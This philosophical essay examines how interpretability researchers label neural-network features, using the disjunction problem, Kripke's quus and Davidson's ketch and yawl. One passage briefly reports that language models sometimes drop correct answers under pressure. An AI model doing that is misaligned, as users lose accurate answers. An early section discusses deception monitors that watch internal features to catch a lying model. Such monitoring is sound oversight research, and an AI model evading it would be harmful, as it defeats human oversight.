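# Assigning content to features of neural networks: error and difference of concept

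## What features are and how they get their labels

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies what happens inside trained neural networks. Engineers design the training procedure, but nobody writes down what the network learns, which is stored as numbers, often billions of them. To explain what the network has learned, researchers look for patterns of activity that recur across many inputs, treat each pattern as a unit, or feature, and give it a short label such as "curve", "horse" or "deception". Each label is a possibly mistaken claim about what the activity means.

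Whether a feature activates in error can matter a good deal. One hope for the field is to catch a model lying by watching its internal activity. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) discusses this hope at some length. Suppose a developer sets up such a monitor, and a feature labeled "deception" becomes active while the model writes dialogue for a novel. Fiction is full of false sentences that are not lies. The network may have mistaken the story for a lie, it may have a single category for all untrue statements, including fictional dialogue, or a researcher may have given the feature the wrong label.

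### Activations, neurons and directions

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes in numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes on a single number, its activation. Images enter the network as pixel values, and text enters as tokens (words or pieces of words). For any one input, a layer's activations form a list of numbers, which is a point in a space with one dimension for each neuron in the layer.

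A direction in that space is a weighted combination of neurons. Its activity is the sum of the neurons' activations, each multiplied by the direction's weight for that neuron. If three neurons have activations of 2, 0 and 1, and the direction has weights of 0.6, 0 and 0.8, its activity is 1.2 + 0 + 0.8 = 2. A single neuron is the special case where one weight is 1 and the others are 0.

Researchers looked beyond single neurons because some neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe thousands of hours spent studying the neurons of InceptionV1, an image classifier. Many seemed to respond to one thing, such as a curve at a particular angle or the head of a dog, but one responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition: the network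 represents more properties than it has neurons, so it spreads each property over many neurons, and each neuron helps represent many properties. If so, directions are better units than neurons. But Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their long survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, warn that superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis, that polysemantic neurons can arise even when a network has enough neurons, and that some representations do not lie along a single direction. Whichever unit researchers choose, they still have to work out what it means.

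### Feature, content, label

The word "feature" is ambiguous. Iwan Williams, a philosopher, collected examples of this ambiguity in a post titled *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*. Olah and colleagues use the word for things inside the network when they write that "features are connected by weights", but for something in the picture when they deny that the cat-and-car neuron responds to "some subtle shared feature". Philosophers distinguish the two by calling the inner activity the vehicle of a representation and the thing it represents the content. On a map, for example, the lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content.

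The clearest usage reserves "feature" for the activity inside the network, "content" for the property that the activity stands for, and "label" for the words an interpreter attaches to the feature. Anyone with access to the network can measure the feature, and anyone can read the label. Content is harder to establish because no instrument can measure it directly. Williams and colleagues ask what makes a representation stand for cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things. The candidates they list are its relation to the inputs, the outputs, the training examples, other representations, or some mixture of these.

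Much of the technical literature defines features in a way that unintentionally removes the difficulty. For Barez and colleagues, a feature belongs to a concept if its activity both predicts the concept's presence or expression and causally affects it. This works well as a search criterion, but it doesn't specify how accurate the prediction must be or what to conclude when it fails. They add that a concept need not correspond to anything humans have a word for, so an orderly feature may have no good label in English.

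### How researchers find a label

The oldest method is to run a large collection of inputs through the network and look at the ones that activate the feature most strongly. Olah and colleagues did this for their curve detectors, using the photographs in ImageNet. The strongest activations came from clean curves at the expected angle, and moderate ones came from poorer curves or curves slightly off the angle. They also generated images to excite the neuron as much as possible, drew artificial curves, and rotated photographs until one detector stopped responding and its neighbour started. They then read the weights that feed into the neuron, checked which later neurons use it, and built a replacement by setting its weights by hand. Few features are tested nearly this thoroughly, and even after all seven tests they allowed that some rare second kind of input might also activate the neuron.

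A probe works in the opposite order, since the label comes first. A researcher who wants to find "horse" collects pictures with and without horses, tags them, records the network's activations on each, and trains a simple classifier to predict the tag from the activations. If the classifier is linear, its weights are a direction, which becomes the candidate feature. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, hold that a successful probe shows only that the information is present in the layer and that a classifier can decode it. It does not show that the network represents horses there or uses the information.

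Probes only find what somebody thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks activity down without any tags. Its encoder turns the activations *h* into a much longer list of numbers *z*, most of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activations from that list as a sum of fixed directions:

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Training in the standard version minimises the squared difference between *h* and its reconstruction, plus a penalty λ times the summed sizes of the entries of *z*. A larger λ means fewer features active at once and usually a worse reconstruction. Each entry of *z* is a feature, and each *d* is its direction. The objective includes no reference to horses or any other property of the world, so labels have to come from a separate step after training. The method can also produce absorption, where a general feature fails to become active because a more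 specific one has taken over its direction. For example, a "horse" feature might stay inactive on white horses because a "white horse" feature covers them. An interpreter who didn't know about absorption could easily mistake this for a failure to recognise the horse.

Sparse autoencoders can produce millions of features, far too many for people to read, so language models now write most of the labels. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced this approach in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, using GPT-4 to explain neurons in GPT-2, an older OpenAI model. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI*, GPT-4 first receives texts and a neuron's activations on them, and writes an explanation. It then simulates how a neuron that fitted the explanation would behave, and the explanation is scored by how closely the simulated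 activations match the real ones.

The procedure has since become more careful. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the labelling model receives up to ten of the strongest examples for a feature and five from each quartile of its nonzero activity, so that weak activations count too. A different model then predicts whether the feature is active in a text excerpt, given only the excerpt and the description. The test set includes hard cases, in which the feature is inactive but a similar one is active. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, object that labels of this kind still rest on outside observation and tend to be superficial. They instead insert a feature's direction into a language model and train the model's later layers to describe it.

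High scores need some caution. Joshi and colleagues cite work in which automatic labels scored well even on random structure.

The remaining method is to raise or suppress a feature by hand and see what changes in the output. The best-known case is a direction in language models that steers them towards or away from refusing a request. Intervention gives stronger evidence than any list of inputs because it shows that the feature affects the output. Barez and colleagues point out that it does not show that refusal is represented only in that direction, or that the direction captures all of it. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) proposes an observational test and an intervention test for labels. To pass the first, a neuron must be active on all the inputs that refer to the concept in the label, and on no others. To pass the second, the neuron must be a causal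 link through which the concept affects the model's behaviour.

### A cow at night

Suppose a network that processes photographs has a feature whose strongest activations all come from pictures of horses, and a researcher labels it "horse". The feature later turns out to be strongly active on a photograph of a cow taken at night.

The example is an old one in the philosophy of mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives a version with a dog and a fox in poor light, and traces the best-known form of the problem to a 1984 paper by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, and the philosopher Steve Petersen applied the cow example to neural networks in a published dialogue, *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*.

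The photograph has at least four possible explanations. The feature may stand for horses, in which case the network made a mistake, since there was no horse. The network may instead sort animals differently from us, with one category that includes both horses and cows at night, in which case the feature was correctly active. The researcher may have picked the wrong property, if the feature stands for a horse-shaped outline, which a cow in the dark can also have. Or the feature may be polysemantic, with horses and cows at night as separate meanings, no more connected than cat faces and the fronts of cars.

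| Verdict | Content of the feature | Activity on the cow | The label "horse" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake | horses | error | right |
| Wider category | a single kind that covers horses and cows at night | correct | too narrow |
| Wrong label | horse-shaped outlines | correct | names the wrong property |
| Several meanings | horses and, separately, cows at night | correct | incomplete |

The line between a wrong label and a difference of concept is not sharp. If the network's category is wider than ours, "horse" is not quite the right label, so that case could also count as a wrong label. We keep the two separate because they need different fixes. An interpreter who wrote "horse" instead of "horse-shaped outline" can replace one English phrase with another, but a category that lumps horses with cows at night may have no ready English name.

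Suppose a feature's activations are 9 for a horse at noon, 7 for a horse at dusk, 0 for a cow at noon and 6 for a cow at night. One could say that the network made a mistake, that its category is wider than "horse", that the feature detects an outline, or that it has two meanings. All four interpretations are consistent with the record, which contains only pictures and activation levels. Joshi and colleagues would call them an equivalence class, a set of hypotheses that we cannot distinguish using the available interactions with the model.

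More photographs may not settle whether a network is making a mistake or its feature represents a wider category. High activity on a thousand more photographs of cows at night fits both explanations. Testing the feature on a wooden statue of a horse, which has the animal's outline but is not the animal, may not settle the question either, because activity on the statue can be counted as a second mistake. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because an error can always be reinterpreted as a success by giving the feature the content "A or B".

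The standard methods do not settle whether a feature has made a mistake or has a broader meaning, and some of them favor the broader label. A probe for "horse" counts the cow as a false positive only because the researcher tagged that photograph "no horse". If the probe were trained for "horse or cow at night" and the photograph tagged to match, the same activity would count as a hit. Automatic scoring measures how well a label agrees with the feature's activity, so "horse or cow at night" will outscore "horse" on this record even if the network did mistake the cow for a horse. Requiring a neuron to be active on all and only the matching inputs creates the same problem, because a feature that ever makes a mistake cannot meet that standard under its correct label. In the dialogue, Wentworth applies this point to polysemanticity, saying that a feature that does stand for horses, in a network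 that is sometimes wrong about them, may look to an interpreter like a feature with several meanings. Some of what researchers classify as polysemanticity could therefore be error.

Polysemanticity is perhaps the easiest of the four to make progress on. Olah and colleagues said that their cat-and-car neuron does not respond to something cats and cars have in common, because the images they generated to excite it contained whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, but no blend of them. An interpreter could generate images for the horse feature in the same way. Two separate clusters would be evidence against a single wide category, though a network that simply errs on dark pictures might well produce them too. Interventions reveal more, because they show how the rest of the network uses the feature. But Joshi and colleagues argue that neither automatic labels nor interventions determine a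 feature's meaning precisely. They argue that this requires counterfactual evidence about what the output for the same photograph would have been if the feature's activity had been different, and such evidence is hard to get.

The first question is what, beyond the list of inputs, would decide between the verdicts, and the second is whether anything has to. One might hold that the feature means "horse" or something else even if no evidence could settle which, or that where nothing settles it, there is no single correct label. The third question concerns what the interpreter and the network have in common. Anyone who shows photographs to a network can at least look at the same photographs, but a language model trained only on text receives tokens and has never encountered a horse or a cow. The philosopher Donald Davidson held, in his account of triangulation, that meaning depends on two parties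 reacting to a common cause and to each other. If he is right, it is not obvious what evidence an interpreter of such a model could use.

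## Error: why correlation alone does not fix a meaning

Most methods for finding a label look for a correlation between a feature's activity and the inputs that a description covers. It is tempting to turn this practice into a theory, on which a feature stands for whatever it correlates with. Several philosophers worked on theories of roughly this kind in the 1970s and 1980s, and ran into trouble over mistakes. The trouble can be put in three steps:

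1. A state that represents something can also misrepresent it.
2. If a state's content is whatever the state correlates with, then everything that regularly brings the state about belongs to its content.
3. In that case the content applies whenever the state occurs, so the state is never in error.

By the first step, a state that can never be wrong does not represent anything, so correlation alone cannot give a state its content.

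The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* uses the slogan "no possibility of misrepresentation, no representing", and illustrates it by comparing spots with sentences. A child's spots mean measles in the sense that, given the right background conditions, she would not have them without the disease. If something else caused the spots, they never meant measles. The sentence "Colleen has measles" keeps its meaning even when Colleen is well, which is why it can be false. The entry holds that thoughts have meaning in the way sentences do, and anyone who says that a network mistook a cow for a horse assumes the same about the network's features.

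Boghossian's *Naturalizing Content* describes a problem for the simplest causal theory, on which a symbol in the mind expresses a property if it is a law that things with that property cause the symbol. If cows that look like horses also cause the symbol for "horse", the symbol means "cow or horse" on this theory.

Fodor (1984), in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*, reaches the same conclusion by considering causes. Only something real can cause anything, so if whatever causes a belief is also what would make it true, the belief is true every time it occurs. Loosening "cause" to "correlate" doesn't help, because correlations can be more or less reliable but there are no "miscorrelations". Fodor still wanted to keep causal theories, which he thought were the best hope of explaining representation at all. He was even prepared to consider that false belief is, in a certain sense, impossible.

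Wentworth and Petersen, in their dialogue, apply the argument to neural networks. They point out that interpretability researchers have started with mutual information and causation, as the philosophers did, and face the same problem. Petersen makes the problem harder by requiring that the mistake be one by the network's own standard. When an image classifier calls a raccoon a cat, we can say it is wrong by our standard. A false sentence in an encyclopedia is likewise false only given what readers take it to mean. A language model that writes "the earth is flat" may be doing its job of predicting the next token very well. A correlation contains no standard, so something else about the network or its history has to supply one. Petersen looks for it in what the feature was selected to do.

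Something outside a feature's content can activate it without any error. In Boghossian's example, a person's thoughts drift from horses to cows, so a horse-thought causes a cow-thought without any mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of a question about what kind of animal is named Fido, which makes people think of dogs without giving them any false belief. Language models probably provide many such cases. If a "horse" feature is active on a sentence about saddles, it would be silly to relabel the feature "horse or saddle" or to accuse the model of confusing the two.

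### The label with no mistakes scores better

Correlations come in degrees, so a defender of the theory could say that a feature stands for whatever it correlates with best. In an invented example, a researcher tests a feature on a large collection of photographs that includes 1,000 horses and 80 cows at night. The feature is active on 940 of the horses, 60 of the cows at night, and nothing else.

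Precision is the share of the feature's active cases that a label covers, and recall is the share of the label's cases on which the feature is active. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

| Label | Photographs covered | Of these, active | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| horse | 1,000 | 940 | 94% | 94% | 0.94 |
| horse or cow at night | 1,080 | 1,000 | 100% | 92.6% | 0.96 |
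| a list of the 1,000 activating photographs | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |

If the feature is labeled "horse", it has 60 false alarms and 60 misses. Changing the label to "horse or cow at night" removes every false alarm but adds 20 misses, and the score goes up. A label that lists exactly the inputs that activate the feature removes the misses too and gets a perfect score, but it doesn't explain anything.

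We can calculate when the label will include a mistake. F1 also equals 2T ÷ (L + A), where L is the number of photographs the label covers, A is the number on which the feature is active, and T is the number in both groups. Suppose we extend the label to a new kind of photograph with g examples, and the feature is active on f of them. T grows by f and L grows by g, while A stays the same, so the score rises whenever f/g is greater than half the current F1. For "horse" the threshold is 47%, and the feature is active on 75% of the cows at night, so the best label includes them. If the feature were active on only 25% of them, the best label would leave them out, and the activity would still count as a mistake.

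So the score treats frequent mistakes as part of the feature's content and only rare ones as mistakes, but there is no obvious reason why mistakes should be rare. Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, considers the possibility that nothing in the world has the colours we experience, in which case our experience is wrong in the same way every time. She objects that the theories of Fodor and others have difficulty allowing for this. A network that classified every cow at night as a horse would be a more ordinary example.

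One could penalise labels for their length. The gap between the first two scores is about 0.02, so a penalty of 0.03 for each "or" would give "horse" the highest score again. Simplicity is reasonable to want in an explanation, and the penalty would get rid of the list. But the researcher sets the penalty, and it would favour "horse" just as much if the network really had a single category for horses and cows at night. The penalty also depends on the language, since it would disappear if English had one short word for the wider category.

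### How researchers have scored labels

The figures above are a simplified version of how researchers have scored features for about a decade. Network Dissection, which Bau, Zhou and colleagues published in 2017, labelled neurons in image classifiers using images with objects, parts and materials marked in them. For each neuron, they took the image regions with the top 0.5% of its activations and compared these with the regions marked for each concept. The score was intersection over union, the area that both cover divided by the area that either covers. A neuron counted as a detector for its highest-scoring concept if that score was above 0.04. This threshold is generous, since up to 96% of the combined area can be mismatch. A neuron can therefore pass it despite making many mistakes or having a badly chosen label.

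In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020), Mu and Andreas looked for closer fits by allowing labels to contain "and", "or" and "not". They labelled one neuron "(water or river) and not blue". Longer formulas gave a higher average overlap, which was almost guaranteed because the search can keep a short formula when no longer one beats it. On our invented figures, counting photographs instead of areas, "horse" has an overlap of 940/1,060, or 0.89, and "horse or cow at night" has 1,000/1,080, or 0.93, so the search would select the longer label. Such labels can be useful, and Mu and Andreas used theirs to construct images that fooled the network. A formula that includes a network's mistakes is a good guide to what the network will do next, but it doesn't mark them as mistakes.

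In more recent tests, a mismatch between a feature's activity and its supposed meaning can count against either the label or the feature. The tests in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* and *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* count it against the label, while tests of feature sensitivity count it against the feature. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) used no written label. They had a language model write new texts resembling those that activate a feature, then checked whether the feature was active on them too. Many features that were easy to interpret did badly.

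Both kinds of test are worth running. But for our horse feature, the 60 cows would lower the label's precision and the 60 missed horses would lower the feature's sensitivity, and neither test has a column for mistakes by the network. Suppose the network has a perfectly ordinary, fallible representation of horses, and the researcher has labelled it correctly. The label and the feature would each score 94%, and the report would say that both need improvement. (With a sparse autoencoder there is yet another suspect, because the feature may be silent on white horses only because of absorption.)

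The same problem arises when researchers compare whole networks. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) examines the "Platonic Representation Hypothesis", which holds that large models trained on different data come to represent things alike because they all approximate one underlying reality. The evidence is that different models tend to treat the same inputs as similar. Landau and Keren object that measures of this similarity cannot resolve Fodor's problem, because they show how a model arranges its inputs but not what any state represents. Two networks that both group cows seen at night with horses would match very well on such a measure.

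Landau and Keren also cite a later result that much of the reported agreement disappeared once researchers controlled for chance correlations, which become more common as models grow. They take this as a sign that the disjunction problem has practical consequences, though it looks more like a different problem. Better statistics can remove a chance correlation, but the correlation between our feature and cows at night is real, and more photographs would only confirm it.

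### Counting only the right causes

The obvious repair is to count only some of a feature's causes towards its content. We might count only what activates the feature in good conditions, such as daylight. Horses activate it in those conditions but cows don't, so its content would be "horse".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two replies to this, both from Fodor. First, the daylight record fits "horse in daylight" as well as "horse". Second, even if the feature does mean "horse" by day, we still need a reason why it should mean the same after dark, since the night record would give it the content "horse or cow". A further difficulty is that choosing daylight already assumes something about what the feature is for. Daylight is a good condition for recognising horses, but dusk might be better for detecting dark shapes against a pale sky.

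The philosopher Fred Dretske proposed that a state's content is fixed during a period of learning, when a teacher makes sure that only the right things cause the state. Anything else that causes it later produces a false belief. One objection is that nobody can say when a child has stopped learning a word. This is less of a problem for networks, at least if their engineers stop training them at a recorded step. The other objection applies to networks more easily. If the cow at night had appeared just before training ended, it would have activated the feature then too, so we could equally say that the network had learned "horse or cow at night". Replying that the teacher meant "horse" doesn't help, because the theory was supposed to explain meaning without appealing to anyone's intentions.

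Fodor's own later answer was asymmetric dependence. Cows at night activate the feature only because horses do. If horses did not activate it, cows would not either, but horses would still activate it even if cows did not. The link on which the others depend fixes the content.

This theory is appealing for networks because a researcher could test it by changing the weights until horses no longer activate the feature, then checking whether cows still do. But both links may run through the same weights, such as those that respond to a four-legged outline, so breaking either link would break the other. The encyclopedia describes a similar case with jadeite and nephrite, two minerals that people once could not tell apart and called jade. There is no one-way dependence between their links, so the theory gives no basis for saying that a thought is about jadeite rather than nephrite.

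Adams and Aizawa also object to Fodor's theory that a microelectrode can set off almost any brain state, whether or not dogs or horses do. This is far-fetched for a brain, but researchers routinely set a network's features by hand, and this cause does not depend on horses at all. Boghossian argues that Fodor's theory also still needs some possible situation in which only horses would activate the feature. Fodor had criticised his rivals for relying on such a situation.

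None of these repairs is generally accepted. According to the encyclopedia, the recurring objection is that they assume the meaning they are supposed to explain.

### Plus and quus

So far the evidence has been a record of what activated the feature. Its dispositions, meaning what it would do on any input, might provide more evidence. We mostly have to guess at a person's dispositions, but a researcher can copy a network's weights and run them on as many photographs as they like, and so come much closer to knowing all of the feature's dispositions.

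The philosopher Saul Kripke gave an argument in 1982, in a book on Wittgenstein, that this would still not be enough. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, apply a version of it to language models. Imagine someone who has never added numbers as large as 57, and who now works out that 68 + 57 = 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant another function, "quus":

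x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
x quus y = 5, otherwise

Every earlier sum she has done fits both addition and quus. If she meant quus by "plus", the right answer is 5 and she has just made a mistake. The sceptic challenges us to find the fact about her that makes "plus" mean addition, though he doesn't doubt addition itself.

Barman and colleagues argue that pointing to her disposition to say 125 doesn't answer the challenge, because we can still ask what makes the disposition one for plus and not for quus. Kripke's more damaging objection is that people are also disposed to make mistakes. Somebody who regularly forgets to carry is disposed to give wrong answers to certain sums. If her dispositions settled what she meant, she would mean a strange function that gives exactly those answers, and would never get a sum wrong. Appealing to what she would say under ideal conditions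 doesn't help if "ideal" just means that she makes no mistakes.

The horse feature is in the same position. Its dispositions include activating on most cows at night. We can predict what the feature will do from the full set of its dispositions, but we still have to decide which of its responses are correct.

Barman and colleagues report a real case close to quus. They tested models on addition with numbers longer than any in their training. All the models were nearly perfect on the lengths they had been trained on, but their accuracy collapsed on longer numbers. This could mean that the models were adding badly, or that they were correctly computing something that agrees with addition only on short numbers. Barman and colleagues favour something like the second interpretation. They argue that a model that had learned the rule should carry it over to longer numbers, or at worst decline gradually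 because of limits on memory and precision.

That's reasonable evidence, but the inference depends on an assumption about how a system that has the rule would fail. They themselves note that success on longer numbers depends strongly on how a model encodes digit positions. A model might have the right procedure and still fail abruptly at positions it never saw in training.

Kripke proposed that a community's practice of correcting its members determines which answers are right. Barman and colleagues doubt that this helps much with a model under test, because the model is checked only against a benchmark, which is a fixed record of past judgments.

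### Could a feature represent without being able to err?

Someone who thinks correlation is enough can reject the first step of the argument and say that features represent things in a weaker sense, which leaves no room for error. Many people in machine learning already use the word this way. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) sort the uses of "representation" into three levels in *Use and usability*, a survey by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists. At Level 1, a state represents anything about which it carries information. At Level 2, the information must also be relevant to the system's goals, or in a format that the system could use, or both. At Level 3, the system must actually use the state, so that it affects later processing or behaviour. They think the levels suit different research, and don't regard the higher ones as more correct.

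Level 1 lets researchers ask how much a layer keeps of what a task requires, and how much else it keeps, without first agreeing on what counts as a representation. It is also enough for some practical purposes. Someone using the horse feature as an alarm needs to know that 94% of its activity in the test came from horses, but not what the feature means. She also needs to watch the mix of animals, because if the rates stayed the same on a farm with equal numbers of horses and cows at night, only 56% of the alarms would be for horses.

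Level 1 does not single out one label. Suppose the invented test used 10,000 photographs. Whether the feature is active then carries about 0.38 bits of information about whether the photograph shows a horse, 0.43 bits about whether it shows a horse or a cow at night, and the maximum, 0.47 bits, about whether it is on the list of activating photographs. At Level 1, the feature represents all three. Baker and colleagues say much the same of certain cells in the visual cortex, which could represent an edge in the image, the boundary of an object or a patch of texture. At this level, they say, the cells plausibly represent all of them.

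Level 1 also cannot explain behaviour that goes wrong. Baker and colleagues imagine a person wearing prism glasses that flip what she sees, so that she reaches left for a cup that is on her right. Her visual system carries as much information about the cup as anyone's, and nothing at Level 1 explains why she misses it. Hallucination is a problem too, because it is unclear what in the world the state would carry information about. The weak notion is so permissive that heart rate represents excitement and green leaves represent past sunlight.

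The argument therefore doesn't apply to a researcher who keeps the weak notion, but that researcher can no longer say that the network got the cow wrong. This matters little for comparing layers or calibrating an alarm, but it rules out the explanation most people would give for why an image generator turned a cow into a horse.

Level 2 allows for error again, but what counts as an error depends on the task the researcher assumes. People often see faces in electrical outlets. Suppose a brain area responds to outlets exactly as it does to faces. At Level 1, it correctly represents "face or outlet". At Level 2, its response to an outlet is a misrepresentation if we assume its task is to identify other people, but not if we assume its task is to find anything with a face-like arrangement of parts. Baker and colleagues say that Level 2 has no way to settle disagreements about which task to use.

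At Level 3 the researcher starts from an actual failure and looks for the state that caused it. If a robot's hand closes on empty air, some state inside the robot probably had the effect that would have been right if an object had been there. Sometimes the error is in how later processing uses a state. With the prism glasses, the information is there but the reaching system misuses it, so a feature can be correct even when the rest of the network misuses it.

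This brings us closer to a standard that belongs to the system, but even Baker and colleagues don't claim that knowing a state's causal role is enough to identify a single content. If the later layers of our network treat horses and cows at night the same way, the feature's effect when the input is a cow could be suited to a horse, or to any member of a wider category that the network has and we don't.

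## Difference of concept: when an apparent mistake is another way of sorting

To say that a network has its own category and applies it correctly, we need some idea of what it means for two systems to have different concepts. Their concepts can differ in at least three ways.

Concepts differ most obviously in extension, the set of things a concept applies to. Russian speakers must call lighter blues *goluboy* and darker ones *siniy*, while English uses "blue" for both. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov et al., 2026) uses this example and adds that having a word is not the same as having a representation. An English speaker can tell a pale blue shirt from a navy one, so a missing word doesn't prove that a concept is missing.

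Concepts can also differ in the inferences they support. Two people might call the same animals whales, but one infers that whales are fish and the other that they suckle their young. In a network, a feature's effect on later layers is the counterpart of an inference. Two features could be active on the same sentences about whales, but one might make "fish" more likely in the output and the other "mammal".

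Finally, two systems can differ in what they treat as similar. The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors pictures concepts as regions in a space whose dimensions are the respects in which things resemble each other. Suppose a system compares animals by outline and colour:

distance² = a × (difference in outline)² + b × (difference in colour)²

Suppose horses and cows differ by 1 in outline, and brown and white animals differ by 1 in colour. If the weight on outline is a = 4 and the weight on colour is b = 1, a brown horse is at distance 1 from a white horse and 2 from a brown cow. If we swap the weights, the brown horse is closer to the brown cow than to the white horse. Two systems with these different weights could still draw a boundary around all the horses and agree on every animal so far, but they might well disagree about an unfamiliar one.

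An interpreter can look for these differences by running more inputs, changing a feature by hand and watching the output, and measuring distances between activations. But the whale example shows a difficulty, because someone who thinks whales are fish may have either a different concept of a whale or the same concept as us and a false belief.

### The ketch and the yawl

Ketches and yawls are two-masted sailing boats that differ mainly in where the smaller, rear mast stands. Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, imagines that a ketch sails past and your companion says, "Look at that handsome yawl." He may have mistaken the ketch for a yawl. But if your companion has good eyesight and a clear view, Davidson thinks it more plausible that he uses the word "yawl" a little differently from you and has made no mistake about where the mast stands.

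We can observe that your friend holds a certain sentence true, which depends both on what he means by it and on what he believes about the boat. A change in one can offset a change in the other. If he means yawl by "yawl", we have to attribute to him a false belief about where the mast is, but if he also uses the word for ketches, we can attribute a true one. Both interpretations predict the sentence he uttered. Davidson concludes that when others think differently from us, neither a general principle nor any evidence can force us to place the difference in their beliefs rather than in their concepts.

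Davidson uses the friend's eyesight as evidence, but he denies that evidence can *force* a verdict. Suppose we asked the friend to draw a yawl and he put the mast right at the stern. We would naturally say that he shares our concept and misjudged the boat. Someone could reinterpret the drawing as well, but would soon have to attribute very strange beliefs about other things to the friend. Davidson expects interpreters to avoid this by treating speakers as right about most things, a policy known as charity, and by using what they know about how people make mistakes.

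A feature doesn't hold sentences true, but its high activity on a cow at night also depends both on what the feature stands for and on how well the earlier layers have made out the animal. A well-lit photograph is the counterpart of good eyesight. The horse feature responded to a cow at night but not to a cow at noon. Since it responds to cows only when the view is poor, Davidson's reasoning favours treating the response as a mistake. If cows at noon activated it just as strongly, a wider category would be the better guess. This reasoning supports one verdict over the other but doesn't prove it, because Fodor's objections to relying on good conditions still apply.

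### Arthritis in the thigh

Tyler Burge's *Individualism and the mental* (1979) describes a patient who thinks he has arthritis in his thigh. He can't have, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. It would be easy to treat him like the friend on the shore and say that he uses "arthritis" for a wider class of ailments, so that his belief is true, but this seems wrong. According to a review of Burge's *Foundations of Mind* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, when the doctor corrects him, the patient gives up his view and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh. He was mistaken, because he meant by "arthritis" what doctors mean by it.

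Burge then imagines the same man in a community that does use "arthritis" for a general class of rheumatoid ailments. In McKinsey's summary, the man is internally the same in both situations until the doctor corrects him, and only his social and linguistic surroundings differ. Yet in the second community he seems to have no beliefs about arthritis. Burge concludes that what a person believes depends partly on how the people around him use words.

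Something similar may hold for a language model's words. A model that writes "arthritis in the thigh" has learned the word from people who mostly use it in the standard way, and its readers understand it that way. If a user points out that arthritis affects only joints, the model will often correct its answer. This looks like the patient's deference, but models also sometimes abandon correct answers under pressure. The patient defers because he thinks the doctor knows better, so a fairer test would be whether the model accepts good corrections and resists bad ones. Even if the model failed this test, we would still call its original sentence false, because we read it as English.

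Burge's reason for calling the patient mistaken doesn't carry over to a network's internal features, because a feature isn't a word that other people use and correct in conversation. Training provides a kind of correction by scoring an image classifier's answers against human tags. But it changes the features in whatever way improves the answers, which need not bring each feature into line with a human word.

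As a result, the meaning of a model's word can differ from the content of the feature behind it. Suppose a model has a feature for a wider class of ailments than arthritis, and usually produces the word "arthritis" when that feature is active. If it says that someone has arthritis in the thigh, the sentence would be false, but the feature would be correctly active. An interpreter who labelled the feature "arthritis" because the model produces that word would wrongly conclude that the feature was active by mistake.

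Philosophers disagree about how much the arthritis case shows even for people. According to Egan's *Must psychology be individualistic*, Burge takes such cases to undermine the view that psychology should classify mental states by what is inside the individual. *Les experiences de Burge et les contenus de pensee* (Seymour 1992) argues that the case affects how we attribute attitudes to people but not the contents that cognitive psychology deals with. Interpretability is closer to cognitive psychology than to everyday talk about what people believe, so if Seymour is right, we should not expect the arthritis case to tell us much about features. But Burge's general thesis doesn't require deference. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* describes it as the view that the natures of most representational states depend on things beyond the individual's own body and characteristics.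 A feature's content could depend on the network's surroundings in this way without any deference.

### Could a whole scheme be untranslatable?

A network that puts cows at night with horses differs from us over one category. A more extreme case would be a machine whose entire system of categories, which philosophers call a conceptual scheme, had nothing in common with ours. Davidson argues for most of his article that we cannot make sense of a scheme radically different from our own.

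Davidson begins by tying schemes to languages. People have different schemes only if we cannot translate one's language into the other's. A totally different scheme would then be a language of which we could translate no significant part, and we would need some reason other than translation to think that it is a language and not just noise. Davidson finds two suggestions in the writers he criticises, that a language organises the world (or our experience of it) and that a language fits the world (or our experience of it).

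Against the first suggestion, he points out that you can organise a closet by arranging the shoes and shirts in it, but you would be baffled if someone told you to organise the closet itself and not its contents. A language that organises the world likewise has to sort the things in the world. If it sorts events such as losing a button or stubbing a toe, it must already be very like our own.

The second suggestion takes longer to answer. A theory that fits all possible evidence, past, present and future, is simply a true theory. An alien scheme would therefore be, in Davidson's phrase, "largely true but not translatable". To show that this makes no sense, he relies on a test that the logician Alfred Tarski proposed for theories of truth. For every sentence *s* of a language, the theory should imply a statement of this form:

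*s* is true if and only if *p*

Here *p* is a translation of *s* into the language in which we state the theory. For German, one such statement is that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white. Davidson thinks we cannot understand truth, as applied to languages, independently of translation. If he is right, we cannot say that an untranslatable language is largely true.

Davidson also considers a way around this: we might be able to translate Saturnian into English, and the Saturnians might be able to translate Plutonian into Saturnian, although nobody could translate Plutonian into English. He asks how we would know that the Saturnians were translating. If they told us so, we would have to wonder whether we had translated *them* correctly.

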